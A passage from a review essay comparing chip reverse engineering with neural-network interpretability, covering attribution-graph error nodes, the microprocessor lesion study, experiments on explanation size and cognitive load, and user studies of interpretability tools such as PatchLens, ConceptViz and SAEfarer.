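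The programs that interpret a netlist also make errors. One of their tasks is to work out which wire in a group carries the ones, which the twos, which the fours and so on. On the six other designs, Klix and colleagues' improved program produced an order for 86% of the groups on average, and 97% of the orders they could check were correct. If the unchecked orders were correct at the same rate, the program ordered about 83% of all the groups correctly.

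Netlists extracted from photographs of a chip are harder to get right, and Karadağ and colleagues conclude that fully automated recognition will remain unrealistic. They add that researchers often measure accuracy by comparing pixels, which doesn't fully reflect whether the circuit is right, because a few wrong pixels can make two separate wires look connected. For FPGAs, many studies claim to decode configuration files with 100% accuracy, but one of them tested its method on nothing larger than a 3-bit adder.

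With a neural network, the errors arise when software translates the network into features. Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a small model, built with their largest feature dictionary for that model. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary text, because they chose prompts on which the original was correct but without high confidence.

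To draw an attribution graph, researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the stand-in and the original network on the prompt being analysed. The corrected stand-in then produces exactly the same output as the original, however poor its features are. So although matching outputs are evidence that a chip's netlist is right, they are not evidence that the stand-in's features are good.

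Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of influence on important nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an auditor can trace all the way back to the prompt. One representative graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

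The replacement score is lower because the gaps add up along a path. Suppose 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, and a path has 2.3 steps, the average in another of their graphs. An auditor can then trace this share back to the prompt:

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

With dictionaries whose features act on only one layer, completeness was 0.78 and the average path had 3.7 steps. The same calculation, 0.78 to the power of 3.7, gives 0.40, close to the measured replacement score of 0.37. The match may be partly luck, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues write that, in practice, error nodes are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

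The part that an auditor can trace may also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activity of the original model and the stand-in and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. The graph shows error nodes but doesn't mark arrows that misrepresent the original model, so an auditor could remember everything correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from such an arrow.

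### Whether chip tools are more mature

Few papers on chip reverse engineering come with tools that others can use, even though it is the older field. Karadağ and colleagues tried to obtain and use the software and data that accompany the 187 papers in their review. Only 31 papers offered any, and two of them shared the same material, which left 30 sets to test. Five were no longer accessible. All 20 available programs ran, but 14 needed adjustments first. The reviewers could reproduce the key results of seven papers.

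Most of the other attempts failed because the netlists, images or scoring programs needed for the test were missing. The original results may still be correct, but other researchers can't easily check or build on them. Government agencies and companies may have better tools that they keep secret. Published work on photographing chips mostly concerns manufacturing technology introduced between 1999 and 2010.

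Klix and colleagues' software is among the seven successes, although Klix also co-wrote the review. Even so, their analysis of the iPhone chip required a lot of manual work. The netlist had 5,496 gates after they simplified it and replaced complex components with basic ones. Programs assigned 3,251 gates (59%) to a structure, the researchers assigned 1,319 (24%) by hand, and 926 (17%) remained unassigned. They describe manual inspection and correction as "inevitably necessary". An early mistake could spoil later steps, and sometimes they could not find where an error had begun. They also spent weeks tracing signals through the simulation by hand, which they call tedious and error-prone.

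They then automated much of this work and tested the new tools on a signal-processing circuit whose design was public. The test took a few days, compared with months for the iPhone chip. The tools probably account for only part of the difference, because the second netlist had about a fifth as many gates and the months on the iPhone chip included building tools from scratch.

The last step, interpretation, remained manual in both cases. The team gave a signal-processing expert a Python version of the algorithm, so the expert didn't have to think about individual gates. For the second circuit, the expert drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one, despite not knowing what kind of design it was.

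*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of tools, recorded which ones have open-source code but did not assess the quality of the studies behind them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, lists two familiar problems: researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, and finding circuits takes extensive manual work. Sharing work seems easier than in the chip field, however. Several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method, and Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia. Chip tools are therefore not clearly more mature. Their main advantage is that an analyst can run the recovered circuit and compare it with the real one.

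### When the method is the obstacle

A good memory doesn't help if the method produces the wrong information. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this by studying the MOS 6502 processor with common methods from neuroscience. They had a complete netlist and could record every transistor while the simulated processor started up three video games. They also knew what a good explanation looks like, because engineering students learn that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then, for example, sends two numbers from its registers to a unit that adds them.

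"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. At most 385 transistors remained, and some of these were necessary for only one game. Even those transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor.

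Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording show as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical test of which parts of the processor influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A third method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals. Some of these matched the processor's clock, but knowing that a processor has a clock does little to explain how it computes.

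Each of these findings is easy to remember. "This transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong" is a single item, but it would mislead even a reader with unlimited working memory. Jonas and Kording didn't test anyone's memory, so their study can't show how much memory matters when the method is good. But it does show that a failure to understand a system doesn't prove that the reader was overloaded.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, but see little reason to expect their study's methods to work better on brains. They also concede that starting a game involves many functions at once, and that disabling transistors while the processor repeated a single calculation might have been more informative. In reply to the study, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises disabling one element at a time. Elements depend on each other, so even an exhaustive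 series of such tests can give a false picture. For example, if either of two transistors can do the same job, disabling just one has no effect, so both appear useless.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that researchers need a formal definition of successful reverse engineering. It proposes that the result should be a summary that is both faithful and economical. A full netlist of the MOS 6502 is faithful but too detailed to be a summary. Working memory is relevant to economy because people can reason with an explanation only if it is simple enough to hold in mind.

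An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, suggests that neuroscientists lack a theory of how the effects they discover arise from underlying mechanisms. In the iPhone analysis, Klix and colleagues could search for adders because they already knew how adders work, which supports the idea that prior theory helps. Auditors have far fewer known designs to look for in neural networks.

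*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) defends the idea of testing methods on a system that people already understand. *InterpBench* (2024) does this for neural networks by providing networks that contain known circuits but have internal numbers similar to those of ordinary networks. These networks could also be useful in experiments on auditors, because the experimenter could check that a diagram was correct before blaming a wrong answer on the auditor's memory.

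## Experiments that vary the size of a model explanation

Someone may misread an attribution graph because the graph itself is flawed. Researchers in explainable AI can avoid this problem by writing the explanation themselves or by using a model simple enough to print in full. They can then vary how much there is to read and see whether people do worse. The best-known of these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and some newer ones have given different results.

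### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules that supposedly came from a system for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. Using aliens meant nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One rule was that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding on a sunny day, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants chose a meal that fitted the rules, checked a meal the system had recommended, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a meal. The rules stayed on the screen throughout.

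The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's conclusion, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. For example, a separate line might define "restless" as "pacing, or humming and cold", and the rules would then use the word "restless". They recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions.

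The table gives the average effect of each additional item, first for the meal experiments and then for the medicine experiments. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 5.

| What the researchers added | Range tested | Extra seconds | Extra rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | 2 to 10 | 1.0 / 1.2 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| A term in each conclusion | 2 or 5 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| A new concept | 1 to 5 | 5.9 / 6.0 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
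| A repetition of a condition | 2 to 5 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect. Lage and colleagues write that the number of rules and the length of the conclusions significantly affected time only in the meal experiment, but by their p-values, these effects meet their significance threshold only in the medicine experiment.

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six more rules. Cognitive load theory predicts a gap like this, because participants could skip many of the rules but needed every concept to reach the answer. However, the extra time doesn't show that anyone's working memory was full, since working out whether a concept applies takes a few seconds even when memory isn't full. A sudden jump in time between three and five concepts would be better evidence, but the researchers fitted a straight line to the times, and its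 slope can't show whether the times jumped.

None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent longer on questions they found hard. In pilot studies, people with a time limit made many more mistakes. The accuracy result is also imprecise. If 85% of answers were right with one new concept, the published estimates imply that about 83% would be right with five, but anything from roughly 78% to 87% would fit the data.

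Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but they are not chunks in the psychological sense, because participants hadn't learned them and had to look up a name like "restless" when they first saw it. Each question was also about a different alien, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning a name. A label on a group of features may likewise slow an auditor down at first and save time only if later graphs use it too.

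An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also reports that named concepts took longer, but concludes that extra rules increased response time the most. The ranking of the kinds of complexity is therefore not very reliable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a recent review, still relies on the 2018 version for the effects of explanation size.

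### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the two versions almost always predicted the same price.

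In the first two experiments, people who saw two weights predicted the model's output best. People who saw eight weights predicted it worst, behind even those who saw none, and also made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments' prices. This is reasonable evidence that a larger explanation can be harder to use, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. The eight-input model may also have confused people by giving the total number of rooms a negative weight.

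Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would correct a model's mistake by including an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. People who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The number of inputs made little difference.

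The researchers suspected that information overload might keep people who are busy with the weights from noticing that an apartment is odd. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights did worse again. With it, the gap disappeared for one odd apartment and was no longer statistically significant for another (p = 0.10).

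This doesn't show that the weights overloaded anyone's working memory. If they had, eight weights should have done more harm than two. The gap still appeared in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-input model, and two weights are hardly enough to fill anyone's working memory. Besides reducing the load, the message told participants what was odd and asked them to take it into account, which would help anyone who hadn't looked closely, whatever the reason.

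Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may explain part of the gap. In the first two experiments, participants predicted the model's output before giving their own estimate, and their prediction stayed on the screen. People who saw the two weights predicted the model's excessive price fairly well, so they had a high number in front of them. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and later revised them with the originals in view. The gap disappeared, although the weights were just as visible. The gap returned in the fourth experiment, even though participants no longer predicted the model's output, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

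Attention seems a more likely cause. People who can see the weights may check the arithmetic instead of looking at the apartment, or may trust a sum they can follow. An experimenter could test the attention explanation by recording eye movements, and the memory explanation by having some participants remember a list of digits while they work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues inferred overload from people's estimates and didn't measure it.

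### A formula for the load of a chart

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to calculate the cognitive load of an explanation before anyone reads it. They used models that predict house prices by adding up a separate contribution from each input. A bar shows a contribution as a single weight, while a curve shows how it rises and falls as the input changes. Curves are usually more accurate, but a page full of them takes longer to study.

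Following research on how people read graphs, they divide a curve into visual chunks wherever it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. Their measure is proportional to

load = *C* + *α* × *L* + *β* × *B*

where *C* is the number of visual chunks in all the curves, *L* is the number of straight-line graphs and *B* is the number of bars. To find *α* and *β*, they timed 305 people as they memorised explanations with 4, 8 or 12 inputs. They give *α* as 1.83 and *β* as 0.686. But in their final equation for reading time, a bar has a coefficient of 0.048 and a curve's chunk 0.039, which makes *β* about 1.23. They may have divided by the coefficient for a straight-line graph by mistake, as that gives nearly the printed value.

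The difference matters even in a small example. Suppose three explanations of the same house-price model use only bars and curves, and each curve has three chunks.

| Explanation | Formula | Load if *β* = 1.23 | Load if *β* = 0.686 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six bars | 6*β* | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| One curve and three bars | 3 + 3*β* | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Four curves | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Replacing three of the bars with one curve makes the explanation slightly easier under the corrected value, but harder under the printed value.

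A deeper problem with counting the chunks in a curve is that the experiment by Abdul and colleagues is no evidence that an extra bend makes the curve harder to read. The first version of their equation included both the number of curved graphs and the number of chunks in them, and in that version each extra graph increased reading time but each extra chunk reduced it. Chunks have a positive weight in the final formula only because explanations with more chunks also had more graphs. The two numbers rose together so closely that their effects can hardly be separated.

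The COGAM program searches for a good compromise between load and accuracy by smoothing some curves, replacing others with bars, and leaving out the least informative inputs. On some of the four datasets the researchers tried, it found explanations that were about as accurate as a full set of curves but had a load as low as that of a few bars, while on others every reduction in load lowered accuracy.

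They then gave people an explanation made of bars, curves or both. They report 398 participants, but their three groups add up to 381. People took longest to study the curves and remembered them least well, although the three groups rated their explanations as about equally demanding. The researchers then showed the explanation again and asked how much the price would rise or fall if one input changed. This time, the people with curves answered most accurately and the people with bars least accurately. A curve lets the reader look up two values and compare them, whereas a bar gives only a weight, which the reader has to multiply by the change. An auditor can normally keep a graph on the screen, so a display that is hard to memorise may still be the best to work with.

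### Newer experiments

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) varied both the size of an explanation and whether people could see it. Its 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some had a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above a certain level. Others had a list of weights, and a third group had a mixture of the two. The trees had two or three levels, and the lists had three or six weights.

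Size made no significant difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results for apartment prices, but with only about 28 people for each combination of dataset, explanation type and size, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The larger explanations also gave readers little more to consider at once. A full tree with three levels has seven questions and one with two levels has three, but the reader follows a single path and so answers three questions instead of two. Adding up weights, like adding up the arrows in an attribution graph, requires only a running total. In earlier interviews with 24 students, some said they ignored inputs with little influence.

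Hiding the tree lowered participants' accuracy from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wines. Guessing would have given 50%. Participants given a list of weights did about as well from memory as with the list in view. The results support the idea that external memory helps with some explanations, but they don't measure the limit of working memory, because participants saw the same explanation repeatedly over 40 questions and could store it in long-term memory.

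Some of the students' mistakes in the interviews were swaps like those in Oberauer's memory experiments. One student compared a value with 0.56, but the threshold at that point in the tree was 0.72.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of the participants, in which a fact becomes easier to recall the more often and recently the person has used it. The model's average accuracy in different conditions closely matched the participants', with a correlation of 0.91. For each participant, the researchers adjusted how easily the model recalls facts until its answers fitted that person's. The resulting number comes from the person's performance in the task, so it can't serve as an independent measure of memory that predicts performance.

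*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), in which understanding has three stages. A person first perceives the parts of the display, then works out what they mean, and finally draws conclusions about the AI. The size of the explanation affects the second stage. In the paper's example, people can follow a decision tree with up to five levels, but one with more than 20 nested branches would overwhelm them.

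Their experiment varied the colours of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an AI's classification. It didn't test this example. The 455 participants each looked at 16 pictures and judged whether the AI had classified them correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. If the researchers counted "correct" as the positive answer, participants accepted about 70% of the AI's correct classifications and 67% of its wrong ones.

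Participants with impaired vision reported more effort and less confidence than the others, but were no less accurate. Labarta and colleagues see this as support for CUE, because difficulty perceiving the display also made the later stages feel harder. But accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall, so the experiment can't show whether the extra effort harms understanding.

People don't always report more effort when they have more to read. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes an experiment with 213 people in which participants reported less mental demand with an explanation than without one. The average rating was 64 without an explanation and 59 with an explanation in the form of rules.

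A separate question is whether people with better working memory understand explanations better. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared people by "need for cognition" instead, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, mostly with help from an AI. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and reported a similar load. Enjoying mental effort is different from being able to hold more items in mind, so this is only weak evidence about working memory.

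Before showing anyone an explanation, Abdul and colleagues tested how many digits each participant could remember and how well they could remember visual patterns. They could have compared these scores with reading times and accuracy, but they report no results for either memory test.

### From predicting an output to finding a flaw

These explanations were much smaller than most attribution graphs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that researchers have classed four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high, while some real datasets in fields such as healthcare have hundreds. At six seconds for each new concept, the 55 nodes of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph would take an auditor five and a half minutes. That would be manageable, but the six-second figure comes from questions with at most five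 new concepts and may not hold for a larger graph.

The explanations were also complete. The aliens' rules contained everything needed for the answer, and the apartment model's weights were the model itself. An attribution graph is neither complete nor fully reliable, so its reader also has to remember which parts are doubtful.

Participants also knew what they were looking for, and could stop once they had predicted or checked an output. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't tell which nodes are irrelevant and may have to keep several hypotheses in mind. This probably makes memory more important than it was in these experiments, but it makes attention more important too. The red message about bathrooms worked because the researchers already knew what was wrong. An auditor could still borrow an idea from their third experiment and write down what the model should do before looking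 at how it works.

*When more precision is worse* (2026) describes a task closer to finding flaws. Participants judged how well an AI had represented a scene, and one possible flaw was relying on background that the AI should have ignored. They didn't rate an AI lower for using the background in addition to the relevant features. When an AI got the relevant features wrong, they rated it higher if it used the background. The researchers tentatively suggest that people wanted at least something in the AI's representation to match the scene. More working memory wouldn't help a reader who notices the flaw but considers it a strength.

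An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without helping them judge it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when given a neutral explanation than when given the predictions alone, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Similarly, an auditor might accept a plausible label for a feature that does something else.

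Most participants in these experiments were not experts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people recruited online on a task about tutoring decisions. Expertise helped, but when the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

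## User studies of tools that display network internals

Most studies of people using tools to look inside a real language model assess whether the tool is pleasant and usable. None of the studies below included a working-memory test, but they do show what people find difficult and how closely people's impressions match their results.

### PatchLens

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people with no background in the field use two research techniques, one of which is the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally predicts the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final prediction step after every layer, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. PatchLens displays the top predictions in a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer.

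The other technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses what a cell contains. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". The same sentence about the Eiffel Tower has its own grid, and the user can drag a cell from it onto the Colosseum grid. The model then runs again with that cell's activity swapped in. If the prediction changes to "Paris", the information in that cell was enough to change the answer.

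The largest model in PatchLens has 126 layers, so a ten-token prompt fills a grid of 1,260 cells, and a patching experiment uses three grids. Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, although users can fold the others away. Some features serve as external memory. For example, clicking a cell highlights the region of the grid that could have influenced it, and a side panel keeps earlier prompts. Two people in a pilot study found the display crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept it dense so that users could see a prediction develop across many layers at once.

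The project began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran the logit lens from a page of code. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. One student gave the model the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in several middle layers, but wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion. Another couldn't look at all the graphs they had produced because "there were too many of them", and wanted to separate running the technique from managing its results.

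That student was asking for a better way to store and sort results, which is a request for external memory. Working memory probably wasn't the limit, since someone with a perfect memory would still have had to look at every graph. Working memory would matter more when comparing the graphs to see what they had in common.

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive guide to how language models are built. Transformer Explainer runs a small, early model and shows its components, but doesn't let users change the model's internal activity. In a session of about an hour, participants used their assigned tool, rated the experience, and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

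| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Reported trouble finding or performing an action | 34% | 10% |
| Reported unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Reported trouble understanding what the display meant | 38% | 24% |
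| Reported overload | 19% | 31% |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. Transformer Explainer users averaged 1.22 more correct answers than PatchLens users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 fewer to 2.78 more. One question depended on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and without that question the gap shrinks to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group also happened to be more interested in AI at the start, and neither group's knowledge was tested beforehand. PatchLens may therefore teach these topics somewhat less well or about equally well, but it is unlikely to teach them much better.

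The difference in mental demand is clearer. Participants gave it a single rating from 0 (none) to 10 (the maximum). Ten of the 32 PatchLens users gave a rating below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. If one user is picked at random from each group, the PatchLens user is 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one. The difference is significant (p = 0.009) and remains so after a correction for the four measures of experience that Lincroft and colleagues compared. The other three measures showed no clear difference.

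It is harder to tell why users found PatchLens less demanding. PatchLens taught far fewer technical terms than the other tool, included worked examples and optional hints, and covered different material. Any of these differences could have lowered the ratings.

Lincroft and colleagues conclude from participants' written comments that PatchLens users had difficulty with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users had difficulty with the material. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and doubted that the dragging had ever worked. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because PatchLens users were also more likely to have trouble understanding what the rows, layers and cells meant. The rows and columns of the grid are the model's own tokens and layers, so someone who can't interpret them has missed something about the model as well as the interface. The comments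 are also weak evidence, because they averaged about 15 words and the two researchers who classified them often disagreed before settling on a joint classification.

Some of the difficulty would probably fade with practice. Six PatchLens users said the tool became easier as they used it, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. This fits what Morra and colleagues suggest, that people use some of their capacity to keep in mind how an unfamiliar task works. Studies of first-time users may therefore overstate the burden on people who use a tool every day.

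### What a rating of mental demand measures

A mental-demand rating measures how hard people felt they were working. It is quick to collect, and designers can use it to spot a tool that exhausts its users. But people may feel they are working hard because of unfamiliar words, a button they can't find, or worry about making a mistake. A working-memory test, such as the one with coloured squares, removes most of these influences and estimates how many items a person can hold in memory.

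Even if the rating depended only on memory, it would combine the person's capacity with the demands of the task. Someone who can hold six items and needs three is using half their capacity, and so is someone who can hold four and needs two. Both might give a rating of 5, and the ratings wouldn't show that the first person has the larger capacity or that the second had the easier task. Random assignment makes it reasonable to compare the average ratings of two groups, because their capacities should be similar on average, but not the ratings of two individuals.

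A low demand rating can also mean that the person missed the difficult part. A reader who follows one branch of an attribution graph and overlooks the other has less to keep in mind and may find the task easy. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, although they answered fewer questions correctly (57% compared with 67%). Both differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat lower demand as a sign of better understanding.

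Within each group, people who rated their own understanding higher also tended to score higher on the test, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. These ratings were less useful for finding gaps in a person's knowledge, since 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

Participants gave a single rating for their whole time with the tool, so someone who was overloaded for five minutes and comfortable for the rest might give the same rating as someone who worked steadily throughout. Errors recorded at each step, as in the program-tracing experiments, are much better for finding the point at which memory fails.

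### Searching for features

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding the features that represent a concept the user has in mind. Li and colleagues used a 26-layer language model with a separate sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features for each layer, or 425,984 features in total. The tool suggests which layer to search and draws a map that places features with similar labels close together. Users can then test a feature on their own text, or strengthen it and see how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues argue that checking features by reading text snippets one by one leads to "cognitive overload".

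Twelve computer science students tested the tool. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After a 20-minute introduction, they had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They had another 20 minutes to choose a subject, such as food or history, and to find and check at least one related feature.

Afterwards, the participants rated their agreement with ten positive statements about ConceptViz from 1 to 5. The lowest average was 4.33, for ease of learning, and the highest was 4.67, for the workflow and for wanting to use the tool again. Of the 120 ratings, 116 were a 4 or a 5 and none was below 3. Ratings this uniformly high are little help in identifying which parts of the tool work best.

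The interviews were more informative. One student said that relevant and irrelevant features sometimes overlapped on the map and that it could take several attempts to learn anything by strengthening a feature. Another wanted smoother colour changes between related groups. A third wanted the tool to suggest explanations and example sentences, especially for complex features.

The study doesn't show that ConceptViz reduces overload, because the questionnaire had no questions about mental effort and nobody tried a different tool for comparison. Li and colleagues also don't report how long the students took or whether they chose the same feature for "negative emotions", which would have been a simple check on accuracy.

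Larger studies of expert users are hard to find, perhaps because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* points out, these methods have had little use outside research. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest with a pilot study of five PhD students researching interpretability or explainability. Their tool, SAEfarer, displays features from a model that sorts news articles into four topics. It can rank the features by how often the model makes a particular mistake on articles that activate them, so users don't have to browse all 6,144.

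The five students explored the model for 30 minutes and gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as good. They mainly asked for more context. SAEfarer shows only a few words around the token that activates a feature, and the students wanted to read the whole article. Without it, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong topic label.

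Most of the students also wanted to see all the features active on one piece of text, and some wanted to find groups of features that tend to be active together. SAEfarer shows the details of one feature at a time, so anyone comparing several has to remember the others or take notes. This probably burdens working memory, but Kerrigan and colleagues didn't measure it. The students may instead have wanted these views because they believed that the model's behaviour depends on combinations of features. Some doubted the features themselves, and one said the tool would be "limited by the quality" of its autoencoders.

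### Rating features and removing them

In an older study, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured what people's judgements about features could achieve. They first asked machine-learning researchers to look at pages about single features and single neurons in a small language model, describe each one in words, and score how interpretable it was from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores.

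| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for matching verbs to their subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Raters found features easier to interpret than neurons, especially the features that mattered for a task. But their scores reflect how clear a pattern seemed, and a pattern that seems clear can still be the wrong one. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described the topic of the texts, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

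They then used features to repair a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They identified 67 features that contributed to its decisions, inspected each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to gendered names or pronouns. The researchers switched off all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

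| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender about 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated most of the bias. The researchers' judgement mattered, because a random choice of 55 features would have removed, on average, about 10 of the 12 that they kept. Marks and colleagues also tried an automatic method that used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. It matched the human choice's accuracy on profession (88.5%) but was less accurate for the worst-served group (62.9%). They gave up on a version that used neurons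 because hardly any were interpretable.

This is good evidence that people can use information about features to improve a model. It also suggests that 67 features need not overload a reviewer, because the reviewer can judge them one at a time. However, judging them separately could miss a fault that arises only when two features interact, if each looks harmless by itself.

Marks and colleagues had created the biased training data themselves, so the reviewers also knew to look for gender. An auditor may not know in advance what a classifier has wrongly learned. Marks and colleagues present the method as one that works even without that knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well someone would do without it.

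### Labels that mislead

No study seems to have counted how often people trust a wrong feature label. Lincroft and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on how users interpret tools that display network internals comes from studies of other methods, mainly ones that score how much each part of the input influenced a prediction. In some of those studies, even machine-learning practitioners trusted the results too much and drew conclusions the methods couldn't support. Auditors might do the same with feature labels, but this is a guess.

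Some labels, however, could mislead. In a demonstration of ConceptViz, a user examined a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool compares how strongly each text activates the feature with how well the text fits the label. One text stood out because it activated the feature strongly but fitted the label badly. It used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was responding at least partly to the word, whatever its meaning.

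Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can also be too narrow. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose strongest examples are all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are about international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle, but it also responds to "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. An auditor who sees only the strongest examples will probably choose the wrong label, even with a good memory.

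Automated scores are not a reliable way to detect such labels. Eight of the high-scoring features that Tian and colleagues tested responded to none of the new texts meant to activate them, though for three of the eight, the problem may be how the new texts began. Tian and colleagues also found low-scoring features that people could interpret easily.

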